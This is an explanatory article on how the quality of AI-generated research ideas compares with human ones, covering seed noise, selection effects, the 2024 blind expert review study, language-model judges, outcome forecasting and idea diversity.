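# Are machine-generated research ideas better than human ones? Selection, execution and the measurement of idea quality

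## What it means for one research idea to be better than another

A research idea is a proposed method or hypothesis for which no one has yet written the code or run the experiment. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now write thousands of such proposals. An ideation agent is a model combined with software that makes it generate, filter and rank them. Other agents write the code for a proposal and run the experiment. Most of the evidence on how these ideas compare with human ones comes from machine learning research, where an experiment can finish in under an hour. In mathematics, by contrast, a computer can check a formal proof exactly.

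The comparison matters now because AI can produce research ideas faster than researchers can test most of them. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) reports that 232,800 agent runs produced 219,655 valid ideas, where "valid" meant only that the agent finished and its output contained an idea. In OpenAI's *Science at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study of more than 1,800 scientists using ChatGPT, 68% had used it to develop research ideas. But generating hypotheses faster doesn't make cell lines grow faster, as Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) points out.

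In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists. About 41% said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 44% said that their main bottleneck had moved downstream over the past two years, towards stages such as physical experiments and data collection. Hall notes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that the respondents came from online panels, so frequent AI users may be over-represented. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the survey did not look at how good the waiting hypotheses were. The backlog could therefore contain good ideas waiting for lab time, or plausible ones that would fail when tested.

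### Idea, implementation and run

In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked language models to improve a program that trains a small language model, with 124 million adjustable numbers (weights), on web text for 25 minutes. The program then measures the model's loss on text kept out of training. The loss is lower when the model gives more probability to the correct next word fragment. The unmodified program is the baseline, the existing method that a new idea has to beat. It reaches a loss of 3.255, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 in 26 for the correct fragment.

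Suppose someone proposes testing a model with a running average of its recent weights instead of its final weights. That proposal is the idea, and it leaves open how quickly the influence of old weights decays, when the averaging starts, and whether it covers every part of the network. Whoever writes the code has to decide these details, and each set of choices gives a different implementation of the same idea. An implementation is faithful if it does what the proposal describes. A program that computes the average but, because of a bug, tests the final weights is unfaithful, even though it runs without errors and returns a score.

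A run is one execution of an implementation. Each run has a seed, a number that fixes its random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the training text. Changing the seed changes the score somewhat, even when the implementation stays the same. In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained the same 1.2-billion-weight baseline with three seeds and got average accuracies of 0.4820, 0.4815 and 0.4853 on twelve tests.

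Hyperparameters are settings that someone chooses before training, such as the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step, and the forgetting rate of the running average. A researcher who tries five forgetting rates and keeps the one with the lowest loss has used the data on which those losses were measured as a selection set. The winning score on that data will tend to be too good, because choosing the lowest loss favors settings that were lucky on that data (the winner's curse). A fair score needs held-out data, which nobody has used for training or for choosing settings.

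### What goes into an observed gain

Say the new program reaches a loss of 3.240. The observed gain is 0.015, and it has at least five parts:

observed gain = effect of the idea + effect of this implementation + effect of tuning + luck of the seed + error from the test set

To use invented numbers, a measured difference of 0.015 might include 0.005 from the idea itself, 0.002 from an unusually good program, 0.004 from extra tuning, 0.003 from a lucky seed and 0.001 from the particular test text. Only a third of the difference then comes from the idea, but a single run shows only the total, not how much each factor contributed.

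The tuning part is the difference between how much the new method's settings were tuned and how much the baseline's were, so it is negative when the new method was tuned less. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), coding agents made about 10,000 training runs in search of better optimisers (the rules that update the weights). The agents did not always retune the learning rate when they tried a new optimiser, and the company's researchers think this led the agents to drop promising directions early.

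A measured gain is the difference between two runs, so it includes the random-seed noise of both. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained five copies of a 300-million-weight model and estimated the standard deviation of the loss at about 0.0082. If the running-average experiment had the same noise (a rough assumption, since the model and the amount of data differ), the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation √2 times as large, or about 0.012. A change with no effect would then show a gain of 0.015 or more about one time in ten. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026) cites a similar estimate, based on 693 runs of unchanged code on a related benchmark, that a check with one seed would count about one in seven useless changes as improvements.

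The size of this noise varies between set-ups. In *AutoScientists* (2026), agents lowered the score on a five-minute language-model training task from 0.99476 to 0.97769 bits per byte, another measure of prediction error. The gain was about seventeen times the measured seed noise of 0.001, so luck is unlikely to explain it. *Who Moved the Frontier?* used a version of the same training program, also for five minutes a run but on a desktop Mac, and estimated the noise at 0.038, which is large enough to have hidden the *AutoScientists* gain.

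Sampling error in the test set is a separate source of uncertainty, since even the same model's score depends on which items were chosen. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) notes that on a test of 30 questions, one more correct answer raises the score by about 3 points. A larger test reduces this error but not the variation from random seeds. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a test of 1,000 items had a sampling error of ±3.4 points, and variation between training runs was roughly twice as large.

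The nanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a 124-million-weight model to a target loss of 3.28 as fast as possible. Competitors measure loss on more than ten million word fragments, so sampling error should be small. The rules (Jordan, 2024, *Modded-NanoGPT*) still require several runs, enough to show at p < 0.01 that the average loss meets the target.

The five-part sum is a way to keep track of the parts and should not be read as a description of how they actually combine. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) varied one source of randomness at a time on five tasks, with 200 seeds for each source in training. The choice of data examples produced the most variance. Random starting weights generally produced less than half as much, and the hyperparameter search produced about the same amount as the starting weights.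 The sources interact, so their variances do not add up to the total. *Pre-training under infinite compute* reports a similar mismatch. Varying only the starting weights gave a standard deviation of 0.0076, and varying only the data order gave 0.0072. Varying both gave 0.0082, compared with the 0.0105 expected if the two were independent, though with five models per estimate, some of the difference may be noise. Bouthillier and colleagues also found that the total variation was about as large as the typical improvement from one published record to the next.

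### Idea quality

If one score mixes all this together, it is natural to use an average instead. The quality of an idea is its expected gain over the baseline across all its faithful implementations and all seeds, for a stated executor and budget. The executor is the person or program that turns the idea into code and runs it. The budget covers coding, tuning and computing time.

Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *The Implementation Lottery*, give a formal version:

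Q_e(s, h) = E[U(s, h, m, r)]

Here s is the task, h the written description of the idea, m a program that executor e might write for it, r the randomness of training, and U the resulting utility. E is the average over programs and training randomness. Their utility includes more than the plain gain, since a program that crashes counts as a 10% loss against the baseline and one that strays from the description is penalized. The narrower definition averages over faithful implementations only, which leaves out crashes, so it needs to be reported with the completion rate, the share of ideas that end in a valid result, good or bad.

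An idea's quality is tied to an executor because nobody can observe how good the idea is without one, and the choice of executor matters. When Claude-4.5-Sonnet implemented its own ideas for the training task of Si and colleagues, 90% of them completed, compared with 78% when GPT-5 wrote the code. The time budget matters too, since a 25-minute limit disadvantages any idea that slows each training step and helps only in longer training.

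Everyday practice is much cruder than the definition. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes a research environment that measures an idea's quality by a single number, which the function value(idea) returns after execution. In the system of Si and colleagues, a model drafts ten code changes for each idea in parallel, and the first one that fits into the existing program is used in the experiment. This is sensible when hundreds of ideas are waiting, but the resulting number is the score of only one program in one run. Reviewers' ratings of a written proposal are an even less direct measure of the idea's quality, and they can change once somebody has carried out the project (the ideation-execution gap).

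### Four meanings of "better"

Even if we knew the quality of every idea exactly, it could still be unclear which of two groups of ideas is better. As an invented example, the table below lists the true gains of ten human and ten machine ideas from best to worst, in thousandths of a unit of loss. A dash marks an idea that never produced a valid result.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
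|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | +6 | +4 | +3 | +3 | +1 | −1 | −2 | – | – | – |
| Machine | +14 | +6 | +4 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −2 | −2 | −3 | – |

| Measure | Human | Machine | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas that ran | 7 | 9 | Machine |
| Ideas that beat the baseline | 5 | 4 | Human |
| Average gain of the ideas that ran | +2.0 | +1.8 | Human |
| Best gain | +6 | +14 | Machine |

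These twenty ideas can support either side. Even the comparison of averages depends on how ideas that never ran are counted. If each counts as a gain of zero, the human average falls to 1.4 and the machine average to 1.6, so the machine average moves ahead. The machine average also depends heavily on one idea, and would be about 0.3 without it.

The right measure depends on how the ideas will be used. A student who has time for only one project and cannot tell the ideas apart beforehand should care about the average or the chance of beating the baseline. A laboratory that can test every idea and discard the failures should care about the best one. Si and colleagues take the laboratory's view and prefer one breakthrough to many safe ideas with a high average. But that requires somebody to recognise the breakthrough. With one run per idea and the borrowed noise estimate of about 12 thousandths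 per comparison, only the +14 in the table exceeds the noise, and not by much.

In real data too, the best idea can come from the group with the worse average. Si and colleagues sorted the 800 ideas that GPT-5 produced for the training task into changes to existing settings and new algorithms. The settings changes had an average loss of 3.254, almost exactly the baseline, and a best of 3.195. The algorithmic ideas averaged 3.894, far worse than the baseline, but the best of them reached 3.170. Part of that lead arose because there were about 680 algorithmic ideas and only about 120 settings changes, which gave the algorithmic group more chances at a good score.

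The number of ideas that beat a baseline depends on how large and how certain an improvement must be to count. Zhao and colleagues retrained 19 published changes to the standard language-model design under one shared recipe (they report 20, but their table lists 19 and the baseline). Twelve scored above the baseline's average, and six did so by more than two standard deviations of the variation between random seeds. Two survived a correction for the number of comparisons, but one of those failed to train stably at 3 billion weights. The recipe allowed no tuning for individual methods, so some probably scored lower than they could have. Still, researchers had already selected, tested and published all of these ideas with a claimed gain, so a low success rate among untested machine ideas does not by itself show that people do better.

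## How ideas are scored before anyone tests them

Testing a research idea can take a person weeks, so many comparisons of human and machine ideas stop at the written proposal. Much of the current debate goes back to one such comparison, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024). Specialists in natural language processing (the branch of computing that deals with human language) wrote research proposals, a language model wrote others, and further specialists scored them all without knowing which were which. The machine proposals scored higher for novelty. ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, published the study in 2025.

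### How the 2024 study worked

Every idea had to be about prompting, meaning getting better answers from an existing language model by changing the text it receives. Such projects need little computing hardware, and the researchers planned to have people carry out some of the ideas later. The seven topics included coding, mathematics and factual accuracy. Each of 49 writers picked one, and the machine side supplied an idea on the same topic. Without this matching, one side might have scored higher by choosing more fashionable subjects.

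The writers, 36 of them PhD students, had ten days and spent 5.5 hours on average. Each earned $300, and the five whose ideas scored highest got another $1,000.

The machine ideas came from an ideation agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a new model at the time. It worked in five steps:

1. The model searched a database for up to 120 papers on the topic and ranked them by relevance.
2. It wrote 4,000 short ideas per topic. Half of the time its prompt included ten of the top-ranked papers, and the prompt also listed the titles of earlier ideas, with a request not to repeat them.
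3. A program removed every idea whose wording was too close to that of an earlier one, which left only about 200 per topic.
4. The model expanded the survivors into full proposals and threw out about 1% as infeasible or already published.
5. The model ranked the rest in a tournament.

The tournament followed the Swiss system used in chess. In each of five rounds, the program paired proposals that had similar point totals, the model picked the better one, and the winner gained a point. For 200 proposals this takes 500 comparisons, while comparing every pair would take 19,900. Only about six proposals can win all five rounds, which is close to the four to eleven the study needed per topic. The researchers used pairs because the model was poorly calibrated when they asked it for scores directly. It did better at choosing between two papers, picking the accepted one 71.4% of the time when given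 one accepted and one rejected ICLR submission, both rewritten as proposals.

A third group of 49 proposals came from the same agent, but the study's first author chose them by hand instead of using the tournament. The agent had also chosen about 17 of them.

All proposals followed one template, from the problem statement to a fallback plan. A language model then rewrote them in a uniform style, and the first author checked that the human ideas had kept their content. In a small test, experts who tried to tell human from machine proposals were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. The machine proposals were still longer, at almost 1,200 words on average compared with about 900 for the human ones.

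The 79 reviewers wrote 298 reviews, two to four per idea, and spent about half an hour on each. They scored ideas from 1 to 10 on five scales with written definitions. On the novelty scale, for example, 5 means an idea differs from existing work but not by enough for a new paper, and 6 means the difference is probably enough.

### The scores

| Average mark | Human | Machine | Machine, chosen by a person |
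|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64* | 5.81* |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19* | 5.46* |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34* |

An asterisk marks a score that differs from the human group's at p < 0.05, treating each review as one data point and correcting for multiple comparisons. The two machine columns share about 17 ideas, so they are not independent. No group's average overall score reached 6, the score for an idea just above the acceptance threshold of a major conference.

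Several reviews of the same idea are not independent evidence, so Si and colleagues also averaged the reviews of each idea and compared the 49 averages in each group. The machine ideas still scored significantly higher on novelty (p = 0.03 for the agent's own choices). Only the hand-picked ideas still scored significantly higher on excitement, and their lead in the overall mark was no longer significant (p = 0.06). Si and colleagues also compared the marks that each reviewer gave to machine and to human ideas, which removes the effect of strict and lenient reviewers. The agent's own choices led by 0.94 points on novelty in this test, but they did not lead significantly on the overall mark in any of the tests. The study therefore supports the claim that reviewers found machine ideas more novel and, less strongly, that they found them more exciting, but it does not show that they thought the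 agent's ideas better overall.

Reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with their scores for excitement (0.85) and novelty (0.73), but hardly at all with feasibility (0.10). Yet their written complaints about machine ideas were mostly practical. They found steps too vague to carry out, datasets that did not fit the question and missing baselines. One proposal required retraining a model with 176 billion weights, although the agent had instructions to keep projects feasible. By contrast, reviewers described human ideas as modest variations on known methods. One wrote, "I don't think this will be a groundbreaking finding, but it will probably work."

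### How far the reviewers agreed

To measure agreement, the researchers randomly split each idea's reviewers into two halves. They used one half's scores to identify the best and worst quarters of the ideas, then checked how often the other half's scores put an idea on the same side. The two halves agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On the same measure, agreement was 66.0% at NeurIPS 2021 and 71.9% at ICLR 2024, both machine learning conferences. Conference reviewers see finished papers with results, which probably makes their task easier.

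The study's appendix splits the variation in scores by source. For the overall score, the variance between reviewers is 1.07, while the variance between ideas is only 0.26. The total variance within a group is about 3.2, so roughly 8% of the variation in a single review comes from the idea. Averaging three reviews raises that share to about a fifth. For novelty, the share is about 14% for a single review and a third for an average of three. These figures are rough because the estimates of variance between ideas have large errors.

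The study could detect a difference between groups because averaging more than a hundred reviews cancels most of the reviewers' personal leanings. A single proposal's score averages only two to four reviews, so picking a project by that score would mostly reflect the luck of who reviewed it.

### The selection built into the comparison

The 49 machine ideas were the top 3.5% of roughly 1,400 distinct ones, by the system's own ranking. The human ideas were whatever each person wrote, except for one of the 50 that the researchers removed because it was close to a paraphrase of a published abstract. Using only top-ranked ideas raises the machine scores above those of a typical machine idea, by an amount that depends on how good the ranking was.

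By a rough calculation, selection could account for anything from a small part to most of the observed 0.8-point lead in novelty. If quality follows a bell curve and the ranking is perfect, the average idea in the top 3.5% lies 2.2 standard deviations above the mean. For an imperfect ranking, that figure is multiplied by the ranking's correlation with true quality. The standard deviation between ideas was about 0.64 points for novelty, so a weak ranking with a correlation of 0.2 would add about 0.3 points, and one with a correlation of 0.5 about 0.7. This is only a possible range, because nobody measured the real correlation and the tournament ranked general quality rather than novelty.

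Whether that is unfair depends on what the comparison is for. If the aim is to evaluate what the agent delivers, its ranking step should be included, because a laboratory would use it too. Testing whether models think up better ideas than people would require equally strict selection of human and model ideas, and the study had no group of human ideas chosen from a large pool.

The human writers were probably not at their best either. Of the 49, 37 thought of their idea on the spot. On average, the writers placed their idea in the top 43% of past ideas they had worked on, so around the middle. Those past ideas had already survived some selection. A submitted idea may therefore have been better than a passing thought but worse than what the same person would choose for a year's work. This lowers the human scores and widens the machine lead.

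On the other hand, the writers chose their own topics, and the bonus gave them a reason to try. The author who chose the ideas for the hand-picked group was the only one of the three who had expected the machine to win (the other two expected no difference). Since the reviewers did not know who had written or chosen the ideas, this expectation could affect the scores only through the choice of ideas. The hand-picked group is best read as the joint work of a person and a machine, and it scored about half a point higher overall than the agent's own choices.

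Length may also have helped the machine-written ideas. *Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 6,000 blind comparisons in which 105 computer scientists judged machine-written proposals against each other. When the two systems were about equally strong, the experts preferred the longer proposal in 53% to 59% of cases, depending on the criterion. Across systems, their overall verdicts followed specificity especially closely. A proposal with formulas and a detailed plan looks better on paper, and a language model can add such detail very easily.

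### Language models as judges

Expert reviews are slow and cost money, so most ideation agents rely on a language model to judge ideas. The usual method is pairwise. The judge reads two proposals with a list of criteria and names the better one. Because judges tend to favor a particular position, a careful set-up asks twice with the order swapped. A tournament turns the verdicts into a ranking, or a statistical model does. Chen and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model on their experts' votes, which gives each system i a strength s_i such that

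P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_i − s_j))

and finds the strengths that make the observed votes most likely. The resulting ranking of systems was very stable. Re-estimating it from random halves of the experts gave an average rank correlation of 0.98 with the full version, even though two experts who judged the same pair agreed only 56.8% of the time on overall quality.

Researchers usually test automatic judges by comparing their verdicts with those of experts. In the 2024 study, five automatic reviewers tried to separate the best-rated quarter of the ideas from the worst-rated. The agent's own ranker did best, at 53.3%. Newer models have done better. Chen and colleagues tested 14 of them against the votes of the study's experts. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), 50 experts each compared one pair of finished reports from automated research projects, and a model judged the same pairs.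 *IdeaScientist* (2026) compares model judges with two experts who scored 50 proposals.

| | What they judged | Model judges with experts | Experts with one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues, 2024 | Best and worst quarter of ideas | 43–53% | 56% |
| Chen and colleagues | Pairs of machine proposals | 60–73% | 57% |
| *The Alien Space of Science* | 10 pairs of finished reports | 68% | 58% |
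| *IdeaScientist* | 50 machine proposals | Correlation 0.51–0.59 (best three judges) | Correlation 0.56 |

The first row is based on about 60 ideas, so each percentage has a sampling error of about 6 points, and none of the judges clearly differs from guessing or from the human figure. The ranker's 53% here is oddly low given its 71% on the ICLR papers. One possible reason is that the ICLR reviews were already public, so the model may have seen some of them in training. Another is that people write up a finished project with its results in mind, and hints of its success may remain after the paper is converted into a proposal.

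In the later rows, the judges appear to match experts or do better. The last row calls for some caution because its judges were compared with the average of two experts, which is less noisy than a single expert's score and so easier to predict. If two experts' scores correlate at 0.56, a third expert of the same kind should correlate with their average at about 0.63. That is slightly above the best judge, though with 50 proposals a gap that small could be chance.

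Judges were weakest on feasibility, where only three of the 14 models in *Ideation Arena* agreed with the experts more than 60% of the time. This matters because machine proposals often fail on practical details. Purpose-built tools are not necessarily better. The survey *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) describes a novelty-scoring tool whose scores correlated with expert ratings about as well as those of GPT-5 Mini, a general-purpose model (0.384 versus 0.385). The survey recommends assessing novelty, feasibility and the usefulness of feedback separately instead of merging them into one verdict.

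### Agreement is not accuracy

A judge that matches the experts perfectly also shares their errors, and those errors can be frequent, as an example from outside research shows. Companies test changes to a web page by showing two versions to different visitors and counting, say, how many buy something. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), fifteen practitioners with at least two years' experience of such tests tried to pick the winners of 50 of them. They shared a theory of what makes a good page and agreed with one another fairly well, with a kappa of 0.53 (a scale on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but they were right only 48.5% of the time, and a majority vote picked 24 of the 50 winners.

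Reviewers can judge some qualities of a research idea from the proposal alone. A well-informed reader can check novelty directly by comparing the proposal with earlier work. In 80 of the 298 reviews in the 2024 study, the reviewer linked to existing papers to show that an idea was not new. Readers can also partly judge feasibility, for example by seeing that a plan needs more computers than a university has. But a score for expected effectiveness is a forecast, because nobody yet knows whether the method will improve results. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) describe how the ranking of human and machine ideas flipped on many measures when people later carried out ideas of both kinds.

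### Forecasting which idea will work

If effectiveness marks are forecasts, it makes sense to train a model to forecast directly and score it against experimental results. For *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of methods that a published paper had compared on at least three benchmarks (standard tests). The task was to predict, from descriptions of both methods, which had won on more benchmarks. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 further on 6,000 such pairs and gave it a tool that searches for related papers. The resulting system got 77% of 1,585 test pairs right.

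The answers might already be in the model's training data. Every test pair therefore included at least one idea published after 1 June 2024, when GPT-4.1's training data ends, and the search tool could fetch only papers from before that date. The descriptions of the ideas left out all results. Descriptions of older methods drew on the original papers, because authors tend to describe competitors' methods briefly and unflatteringly. People then checked the test pairs in four rounds, and the share of wrong labels they found fell from 11% to 2.5%.

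A model could also score well just by recognising which idea is newer, because papers usually report that their own new method won. Wen and colleagues compared accuracy on pairs where the newer idea had won and pairs where it had lost, and found little difference. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas did not mislead the model either. They also had a language model propose hundreds of other possible shortcuts, such as preferring the more specialised method. Averaged over the 289 they could test, accuracy was 81% when the shortcut pointed to the right answer and 69% when it pointed to the wrong one. So the model relied partly on such cues, or on something correlated with them.

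For comparison, 25 researchers judged 45 pairs, five experts to a pair, each on a topic in their own field. The majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), and the trained system did considerably better, with 29 (64.4%). Counting only the best expert on each topic, chosen after the fact, the researchers were right on 27, two fewer than the system. The experts did not agree much, on average matching the majority of their own group of five 75% of the time, compared with 69% if all five had tossed coins.

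The accuracy figures for models in this work are stricter than they look, because an answer counts as correct only if the model picks the right winner in both orders of presentation. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) point out in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* that a model guessing afresh each time would score 25%. GPT-4.1 without the extra training got about 51%, which Wen and colleagues describe as no better than guessing. That description is accurate for a model that guesses once and keeps the same answer in both orders, but it may be too harsh for one whose answer often changes with the order.

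The test closest to real use had 33 pairs from unpublished projects in which researchers had carried out human and machine ideas from the 2024 study. The system was right on 21 (63.6%), and random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve. Each pair compared a new idea with its baseline, so the result doesn't show whether the system can rank new ideas against each other, or human ideas against machine ones.

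Such training may not carry over well to other fields. Mule and colleagues trained a small model with 8 billion weights on pairs from public leaderboards in language processing. On new pairs from the same leaderboards, it scored 77.1%, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. On recent leaderboards from other fields, such as speech synthesis and molecular properties, its best version scored 49.1% and GPT-5 scored 46.0%. Some of what the small model learned was probably specific to language processing. One version began generating explanations that an idea was "more recent", although the descriptions had no dates.

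By late 2026, general models no longer needed special training to forecast better than chance. In *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (2026), two such models compared 18,438 pairs of finished programs for machine learning tasks, and the more accurate model picked the better program 61.5% of the time. Always choosing the more complex program was right 50.8% of the time. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, by Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), five current models predicted how much each of 288 machine-written ideas would change the score on eight data-science competition tasks. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right for 82% of the ideas, and its predictions shared about half of their variation with the results (R² = 0.49). All five models underestimated large changes. They did not favor their own ideas, which is reassuring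 for systems in which one model both writes and ranks ideas.

The 82% comes from a sample that the researchers balanced by asking for half of the ideas to make the score worse. An agent in normal use has to choose among ideas that are all meant to help, which is probably harder. The models also saw the code for each change, and the three strongest did somewhat worse when given only the description. Accuracy also varied a great deal by task. For Opus 5.5, R² was 0.94 on spotting toxic comments and 0.39 on telling dog breeds apart.

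*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from a description of each and the results of earlier experiments in the same project. Predicting no change in score gave an error of 0.61, in units of the project's typical change from one experiment to the next. Even a perfect forecaster would have some error, because scores vary with the random seed. Jaffe and Sherburn repeated 24 of the experiments nine times each with new seeds and estimated this unavoidable error to be at least 0.21. The best models' error is about halfway between 0.21 and 0.61.

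A forecast can be useful without being very accurate if it helps decide what to run first. Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, added forecasting to a research agent that worked on 20 machine learning tasks for 24 hours each. At every step the agent wrote 15 candidate programs, and a language model used a knockout tournament to choose which one to run. The average score, on a scale where 1 equals the best published result, rose from 0.684 with random choice to 0.711. Running all 15 each time and keeping the best would have given 0.748, so reading alone captured about 40% of the possible gain. Letting the model also make small trial runs before choosing, so that it no longer judged by reading alone, raised the score to 0.729, or about 70% of the possible gain.

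## How many ideas are generated, and how varied and original they are

Selection can find a good idea only if the pool contains one. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026) treat each new idea as a random draw from a distribution of quality. The likely quality of the best idea then depends on the number of ideas, their average quality and how much their quality varies. Variation helps because anyone looking for one excellent idea can discard the rest, so a terrible idea does no more harm than a mediocre one.

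### The best of N ideas

If quality follows a bell curve and the ideas are independent of one another, the formula is

expected best = μ + σ × c_N

where μ is the average quality, σ is the standard deviation (the spread) and c_N is a constant that depends only on the number of ideas, N. It is 1.54 for 10 ideas, 2.43 for 80 and 3.24 for 1,000. Going from 10 ideas to 80 therefore adds 0.89 standard deviations to the expected best, and going from 80 to 1,000 adds only another 0.81. Doubling the spread doubles the whole second term.

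A small pool can therefore beat a much larger one. The invented figures below are gains in thousandths of a unit of loss.

| | Ideas | Average gain | Spread | Expected best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, uniform pool | 1,000 | 0 | 2 | 0 + 2 × 3.24 = 6.5 |
| Small, varied pool | 10 | −2 | 6 | −2 + 6 × 1.54 = 7.2 |

The small pool's best idea is better than the uniform pool's, although its average idea is worse. The uniform pool would need about 4,000 ideas to produce one as good, and someone would have to identify it, since the formula assumes perfect selection.

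Variation in the quality of ideas is useful only if it includes unusually good ones. In Si and colleagues' training task, much of the variation among GPT-5's algorithmic ideas came from ideas that were far worse than the baseline. A bell curve is a poor description of such skewed variation.

### Quality and variety in product ideas

Terwiesch and colleagues tried the framework on ideas for a product that college students could buy for $50 or less. They randomly selected 200 ideas from a 2021 MBA class and had GPT-4 write another 200. Half of the GPT-4 ideas came from the same prompt the students received, and half from a prompt that also contained six successful ideas from earlier classes. About 20 college-age Americans then rated each idea by how likely they would be to buy the product.

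The average purchase probability was 40.4% for the students' ideas and 46.4% and 49.3% for the two GPT-4 sets. Of the 40 best-rated ideas, 35 came from GPT-4. The two sides had the same number of ideas and a similar spread in quality, so GPT-4's lead at the top came mainly from its higher average. If quality on both sides followed bell curves of the same width, the 35-to-5 split implies that the averages were about one standard deviation apart. By the formula, the students would have needed several thousand ideas to match the expected best of GPT-4's 200.

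Better wording does not seem to explain the result, because rewriting the students' ideas in GPT-4's style hardly changed the ratings. But a stated intention to buy is a judgement on a proposal, and nobody built or sold the products.

GPT-4's ideas were much more alike in content than the students'. The researchers represented each idea's meaning as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and measured how closely each pair of embeddings pointed in the same direction, with 1 meaning exactly the same direction. The average similarity was 0.22 among the students' ideas and 0.41 and 0.43 in the two GPT-4 sets. So ideas in a pool can be similar in content and still vary in quality, and σ in the formula refers only to the variation in quality.

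Variety of content matters because the formula assumes independent ideas. Two versions of one idea tend to succeed or fail together, so the second adds little. If the qualities of any two ideas in the pool have a correlation of ρ, the formula becomes

expected best = μ + σ × √(1 − ρ) × c_N

With ρ = 0.5, the best of 1,000 ideas is expected to lie 2.29 standard deviations above the average. The best of about 56 independent ideas is expected to be equally good.

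### Why 4,000 ideas can count as 200

Only about 5% of the machine ideas in the 2024 expert study were distinct, so the effective number of ideas was far smaller than the number generated. Si and colleagues counted an idea as a duplicate if its embedding had a similarity above 0.8 to that of any earlier idea on the same topic. The share of new ideas fell as more were generated, and the total number of distinct ideas eventually levelled off. The best of 4,000 independent ideas should lie about 3.6 standard deviations above the average, but the best of 200, which is 5% of that number, should lie only about 2.7 above it.

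Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, used the same agent and got 138 distinct ideas out of 500. Together, the two counts suggest that the first 500 ideas yield about 140 distinct ones and the next 3,500 only about 60 more. The comparison is rough because the topics may have differed. The count also depends on the threshold of 0.8, a judgement Si and colleagues based on reading sample pairs.

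Terwiesch and colleagues compared ways of restoring variety, measuring diversity as one minus the average similarity between ideas. The students scored 0.773 and GPT-4o, a later model than GPT-4, scored 0.679. Giving GPT-4o random personas, such as a nursing student who works night shifts, raised its score to 0.757, and a mixed pool from four companies' models reached 0.763. Asking the model to make its ideas bolder lowered the score to 0.575, partly because many of the revised products had a scent. Generating every idea in a separate session gave the lowest score, 0.452, probably because each session started with the model's most common answers and included no list of earlier ideas to avoid.

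Generating more ideas also helped. As the pool of GPT-4o ideas grew from 100 to 1,000, the average distance from a student's idea to the nearest machine idea fell from 0.546 to 0.478, with no sign of levelling off. The difference from the 2024 study may be due to the subject, since "any product under $50" leaves more room for variety than one topic in prompting research. Later training can also reduce variety, as it did when Si and colleagues trained a model to propose ideas that score well.

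### What kinds of ideas models propose

Ideas can differ in subject and wording and still follow the same recipe. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (Chen, Zhao and Cohan, 2026) looks for such recipes by comparing ideas from models with those in 11,683 published papers. About half of the papers came from three machine learning conferences and half from the journal *Nature Communications*.

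For each paper, a language model extracted the central idea and rewrote it as a motivation and a method. It also picked out the earlier papers that most directly shaped the idea, about six on average. One test for including an earlier paper was whether the authors would probably have had the same idea without it. Nine other model set-ups received only the titles and abstracts of those earlier papers, with instructions to find a gap and propose one new idea.

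GPT-5.4-mini sorted all the ideas, human and machine, by motivation and by method, with seven categories for each. Motivations included a missing explanation, a lack of evidence and a need to connect separate lines of work. Two of the researchers checked 150 classifications, and their judgments agreed well with the model's (kappa of 0.84 for motivations and 0.81 for methods).

| | Human papers | Nine model set-ups |
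|---|---|---|
| Motivation: connect separate lines of work | 12.1% | 47.1–64.2% |
| Method: combine or unify existing work | 5.1% | 22.5–38.7% |
| Entropy of motivations | 0.926 | 0.550–0.758 |
| Entropy of methods | 0.920 | 0.723–0.879 |

Entropy here measures how evenly the ideas fall into the seven categories. It is 1 if all seven are equally common and 0 if every idea belongs to the same one. Raising 7 to the power of the entropy gives the number of equally common categories that would be just as varied. For motivations, that number is about 6.1 for people and 2.9 to 4.4 for the models. For methods, the gap is smaller, with 6.0 for people and 4.1 to 5.5 for the models.

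Giving the models more information did not make their ideas more like the human ones. In a test on 1,000 papers, two models read the earlier papers in full and summarised them before proposing an idea. One proposed connecting separate lines of work 551 times, up from 456, and the other 521 times, up from 489. The share of such ideas also rose when the same two models reasoned at length before answering.

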